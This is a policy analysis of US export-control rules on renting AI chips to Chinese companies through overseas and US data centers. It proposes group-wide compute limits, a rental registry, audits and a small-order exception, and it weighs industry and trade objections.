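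Location verification would make smuggling much harder to hide, but it would not reveal an unlicensed rental, because a chip in Kota Tinggi shows the same location whether a Malaysian bank or Alibaba is using it. The customer's internet address is not much better evidence, since an engineer in Hangzhou can connect through a server in Singapore. Location checks could still confirm how many chips a data center has, which BIS needs to know to apply its 50 percent test. Otherwise, an operator that had secretly shipped half its chips to China could keep counting them to make its Chinese tenant's share look smaller.

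## What changes to the wording and the monitoring would close the gaps?

The most useful change would be to limit the total that one corporate group can rent across all providers, and to set up a registry where providers can see when a customer has reached the limit. Data centers in the United States are a larger gap on paper, but US authorities already have better ways to investigate them. BIS can still change the wording because it is taking comments on the remote-access rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster lists the 12 million limit and how operators add up access among the key issues for companies to raise.

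### Data centers in the United States

Under the current rule, a Chinese company could apparently rent 100,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license. Analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* doubt that the largest US cloud companies would risk renting to Chinese companies, particularly direct competitors. Smaller US providers with idle chips might be more willing.

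BIS can't close the cloud access gap just by rewording section 744.24, because a chip that stays in Virginia has never been exported. It would need a new statute or the emergency powers behind its 2024 proposal on cloud customers. Leah Fahy of the research firm Capital Economics wrote in a report quoted by The Straits Times that Congress looked set to restrict China's remote access further in the defense bill due in December 2026.

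A license requirement would put data centers in Virginia under the same rule as those in Johor. US providers would lose rental income, and some Chinese tenants would move to places where US investigators have less power. A milder clause would require US providers to report any rental above 12 million aggregate TPP to a restricted company. It would cost little, since few rentals are that large, but the tenants could still train their models. Reporting is the better starting point because it would show how many Chinese companies move to the United States once renting abroad gets harder.

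### One limit for each customer group

The current limit applies to what a data center "is providing or will provide", as National Law Review quotes it, so a company can start again from zero with each unlinked operator. To change this, BIS could define the 12 million as follows:

> The total includes the access that all data centers, wherever located, provide to or for the company, its ultimate parent and every company under that parent. Only the party whose new or larger rental takes the total above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP needs a license.

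BIS has used similar language before. Its rules for preapproved data centers counted the chips owned by a company "and all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

The second sentence of the clause protects a provider that already has a small, lawful rental. Without it, the provider could need a license because its tenant signed a larger contract with someone else.

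This wording would affect the big Chinese developers most, since they can divide much of their work among separate sites. It would also affect Chinese groups with ordinary business abroad. If a group's AI laboratory used up the allowance, its shipping subsidiary in Rotterdam would need a license to rent even 20 chips. BIS could avoid this by ignoring rentals of less than, say, 1.2 million TPP, or 75 H100s. A group would then need about 40 separate contracts to rent 3,000 chips without any counting toward the allowance.

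A group limit needs a shared record because no provider can see the others' contracts. If each provider relies on a signed statement from the customer, a dishonest customer can sign the same statement for six providers, and none of them will have knowledge of a violation.

### A yearly limit beside the limit on capacity

The present limit also does not depend on how long the chips are used. BIS could add a limit on TPP multiplied by hours of use, for example 26 billion TPP-hours in any 12 months. This equals about 1.64 million H100-hours, or 757 H100s running for 90 days, which is too little to train DeepSeek-V3.

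Such a limit would treat a service that operates all year the same as a training run. Anyone using 188 H100s continuously would exceed it, including a company that runs a modest chatbot. Sparing every service below 12 million TPP would require a limit of about 105 billion TPP-hours a year, which would never restrict anyone because the capacity limit would always apply first.

TPP-hours would work better as a trigger for reporting than for licensing. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they would have the figures, and BIS would learn about long rentals without having to license every chatbot.

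BIS could also count memory speed, which matters a lot for inference. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes a second instead of 3.35. If BIS capped total memory speed at that of 757 H100s, an operator could provide only 528 H200s. Nvidia's newer racks would still have an advantage, because much of it comes from the links between chips. Each extra measure would also make the limit harder for operators to apply, so TPP alone is probably good enough.

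### Six providers with 500 chips each

Suppose a Chinese group rents 500 H100s for a year from each of six unlinked providers abroad. Each provider has 2,000 H100s and no other restricted customers. The group has 3,000 chips with an aggregate TPP of 47,496,000, nearly four times the limit, but each provider supplies only 7,916,000, which is below it.

The table compares the current text with a group limit of 12 million TPP and with a yearly limit of 26 billion TPP-hours at each data center. The last row applies both limits to the whole group. A DeepSeek-V3 run means the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported using to train that model.

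| Wording | Who needs a license | H100-hours available without one | DeepSeek-V3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present text | Nobody | 26.3 million | 9.4 |
| Group limit | Any provider that takes the group past 757 chips | 6.6 million | 2.4 |
| Yearly limit at each data center | All six, after about 137 days | 9.9 million | 3.5 |
| Both limits, for the whole group | Any provider that takes the group past either limit | 1.6 million | 0.6 |

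Under the group limit, the provider that signs second could supply only 257 chips without a license, and the other four could supply none.

Under the yearly limit, no single data center could finish a V3 run, but the group could copy its half-trained model to another provider when the allowance ran out and continue training there. A time limit is therefore easy to avoid unless it also applies to the group.

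The last row would stop a company from training a model like V3 from scratch within a year. It would do little to prevent fine-tuning, since 1.6 million H100-hours is more than 300 times what DeepSeek used for V3's post-training.

### "Significant", "control" and "linked"

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the undefined phrase "significant volume of compute power" an additional compliance hurdle for existing operators, who have little time to get a license. BIS could replace the phrase with "more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP". An operator renting 500 H100s to a Chinese company would then know that it has no February deadline.

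BIS should also say how to count shared chips. For customers who rent computing power from a pool, it could count the largest number of chips that the operator's software lets them use at once, which operators can cap. For customers who buy only a model's output, it could multiply the number of chips running the service by the customer's share of the output. A Chinese company that buys 3 percent of the output of a service running on 5,000 H100s would then count as using 150 chips.

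The required checks cover more companies than the license requirement does, which has already caused confusion. Jones Day describes the restricted users as including companies "owned or controlled by" people or companies in the listed countries, which is broader than the headquarters test. BIS could resolve this by treating a company as restricted if restricted companies together own at least half of it or can appoint most of its directors. This definition would cover a Singapore startup in which two Shanghai funds each hold 30 percent. But it would also cover some startups that Chinese investors own without directing, and those startups would have to find other investors or apply for licenses.

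BIS could count sites as "linked data centers" if one customer can run a single job across them, regardless of who supplied the software that joins them. This would cover a customer that connects two separately rented clusters itself, but not sites that only store each other's backups. The operator would have to find out what its customer's traffic was for, which could be expensive. A group limit would make most of this unnecessary, since it counts all the chips whether or not they are linked.

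### Small orders from low-risk buyers

A Brazilian hospital that wants one H100 now needs a license. A new license exception for small orders could free BIS staff to work on large cloud rentals, if BIS fixed the faults of the old exception.

A new exception could allow each buyer 3.2 million TPP a year, or 202 H100s, instead of the old 26.9 million. Shipments of about that size required advance notice under the old exception. BIS could count all sellers' shipments to the same ultimate parent over any 12 consecutive months, so that a buyer couldn't use one allowance in December and another in January. Public universities and hospitals with their own budgets could count as separate buyers. The exception could also forbid buyers from renting out the chips, because separate owners could otherwise pool them for one customer.

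Before shipping, the seller would enter the quantity, delivery address and ultimate parent in a registry, which would reject an order that exceeded the buyer's allowance. BIS already had a model for collecting the quantities, since the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile required applicants for AI chip licenses to state the total aggregate TPP of each item.

With this exception, gathering 10,000 H100s would take 50 recipients instead of six, and gathering 100,000 would take 496 instead of 59. A shell company with a hidden owner could still obtain about $5 million of chips and resell them. BIS could reduce this risk by requiring new buyers to prove that they have a site with enough power, or by offering the exception to hospitals and universities first.

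### What each kind of monitoring would detect

The monthly reports to BIS now cover only US-headquartered buyers in five countries. BIS could extend them to every shipment of covered chips and require the delivery address. Sellers already have this information, and it would show how many chips each data center should hold. A registry of rentals would record who uses the chips.

| Scheme | What it could detect | What it would miss |
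|---|---|---|
| Exporter reports | Many buyers sending chips to one address, or more chips than a site can power | Who rents the chips |
| Registry of large rentals | One group renting from several providers | A customer that hides its parent |
| Independent audits | False ownership records, missing chips, unrecorded tenants | Anything outside the sites and dates checked |
| Hardware attestation | Altered software, or a program nobody approved | Who is using an approved program |

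In the six-provider example, exporter reports would show six ordinary data centers with the right number of chips. An auditor visiting any of them would find a lawful rental of 500 chips, and attestation could show that the chips were running approved software. Only the registry would reveal that all six had the same customer, and it would do so when the second provider tried to register.

If the group instead rented through six companies with false owners, the registry would show six unrelated customers, so enforcement would depend more on audits. Suppose 200 large rentals are on the registry, five have false owners, and auditors check 40 at random. They have a 68 percent chance of picking at least one of the five. If they recognize a false owner only half the time, the chance of catching one falls to about 41 percent. Auditors should therefore check new companies and large rentals at a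 higher rate than others.

BIS has recent experience using outsiders for this kind of work. According to the law firm Pillsbury, its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China requires the testing laboratory to meet conflict-of-interest requirements and bars control by a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The laboratory can choose which representative sample to test. Similar terms would suit data center auditors, who also should not get most of their income from the operator.

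Attestation is the least useful of the four for counting rentals, but it is the best way to check the exclusion for recommender systems. BIS could require it only from customers who claim that exclusion.

### Who could run a registry?

BIS could run the registry itself. It has the power to withhold chips, but foreign operators would have to send customer data to a US enforcement agency, and some governments might forbid that. Malaysia could register rentals in Johor under the data center law it is planning, but the disclosures it has announced cover chip imports and electricity, and a Malaysian registry would not cover a rental in Osaka. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, is a poor fit because it includes Russia, decides by consensus and does not include Malaysia or Singapore.

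A registry run by a private operator and supervised by several governments looks more practical, and finance offers a precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required banks and other firms to report derivatives trades to central databases, many of which private companies run under regulators' supervision. Regulators have had trouble combining data from different databases, so a single registry, or at least a single format, would be much better. Finance also has a standard 20-character code for companies, the Legal Entity Identifier, whose records often name the ultimate parent. Companies supply that information themselves, so the code would help match names but wouldn't expose companies that lie about their ownership.

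A provider would enter the customer's code and ultimate parent, the number and type of chips, and the rental dates into the registry. The registry would show only whether the rental fits under the group's limit. It should cover every rental above 1.2 million TPP, whatever the customer's nationality, because a registry limited to declared Chinese customers would contain no information about undeclared ones.

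BIS can't order every foreign operator to join the registry, but it could encourage them to. It could state that a registry receipt for each large customer is strong evidence that a seller has the "sufficient information" the rule calls for, unless the seller has other reasons for suspicion. Suppliers would then ask operators for the receipts, which would give operators a reason to register.

### Who objects, and how strong are the objections?

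Law firms that advise operators stress the burden of compliance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects even the present rule to be onerous, and a registry would add another step. But the registry would also replace some of the repeated questions from different suppliers, and the 1.2 million threshold would leave out most cloud customers. BIS expects only about 100 more license applications a year under the current wording, according to ChinaTalk. A group limit would probably raise that number, perhaps by a lot if BIS made no exception for small rentals.

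The complaint about favoring US cloud companies has some merit. A US company can bring chips into Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for every order. Singapore's ministries have raised the need for "trusted access" for local companies. A small-order exception would not help a Malaysian operator that needs 5,000 H100s. For such companies, BIS could restore something like its preapproval program for data centers and require members to use the registry. US companies could lose their advantage, because the president has talked about restricting the data centers they operate abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

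ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued nearly the opposite in 2024, warning that identity checks would make US cloud companies less competitive. That was a fair criticism of a rule that applies only to US providers, but it is less persuasive against a registry that foreign providers must also join to buy Nvidia's chips.

Southeast Asia would lose some investment. According to The Straits Times, Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at the brokerage CGS International, expected AI spending to slow into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, while investors wait for clarity on licenses. She also thought business cloud services, governments' own AI projects and domestic digitalization would sustain data center investment more broadly. Clearer wording would shorten the wait, but it would not save projects that depend on a single large Chinese tenant, because the rule is meant to prevent those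 rentals and a group limit would prevent more of them.

Tighter limits also give Chinese companies more reason to buy Chinese chips. In the same article, Enrico Chinello of the Swiss bank Julius Baer said that the AI market could be splitting into a US-aligned system and a Chinese one, each with its own chips and models. Charu Chanana of the investment bank Saxo thought such a split could reduce competition and innovation. Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace the rented ones, so the effect in the next year or two is probably small. Over five years it could be large, but it's very uncertain how much of it would happen anyway, since Beijing was already promoting Chinese chips before the rule. China could also retaliate, and Fahy mentions tighter controls on its exports of critical minerals.

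The i2Coalition, the internet infrastructure trade group, objected to the 2024 proposal partly on privacy grounds. A registry raises the same concern, because a leak would reveal which companies are building large models, and when. But under the present rule, a data center may have to show its customer files to a server maker that also supplies its competitors. A registry that answered only yes or no would expose less to other companies, though it would put all the records in one place. The supervising governments would have to agree on who can open the records, and BIS should have to name a suspected violation before seeing a customer's file. Chinese customers may still refuse to register. A provider that wants to keep them could then apply for a license and give the information to BIS directly.
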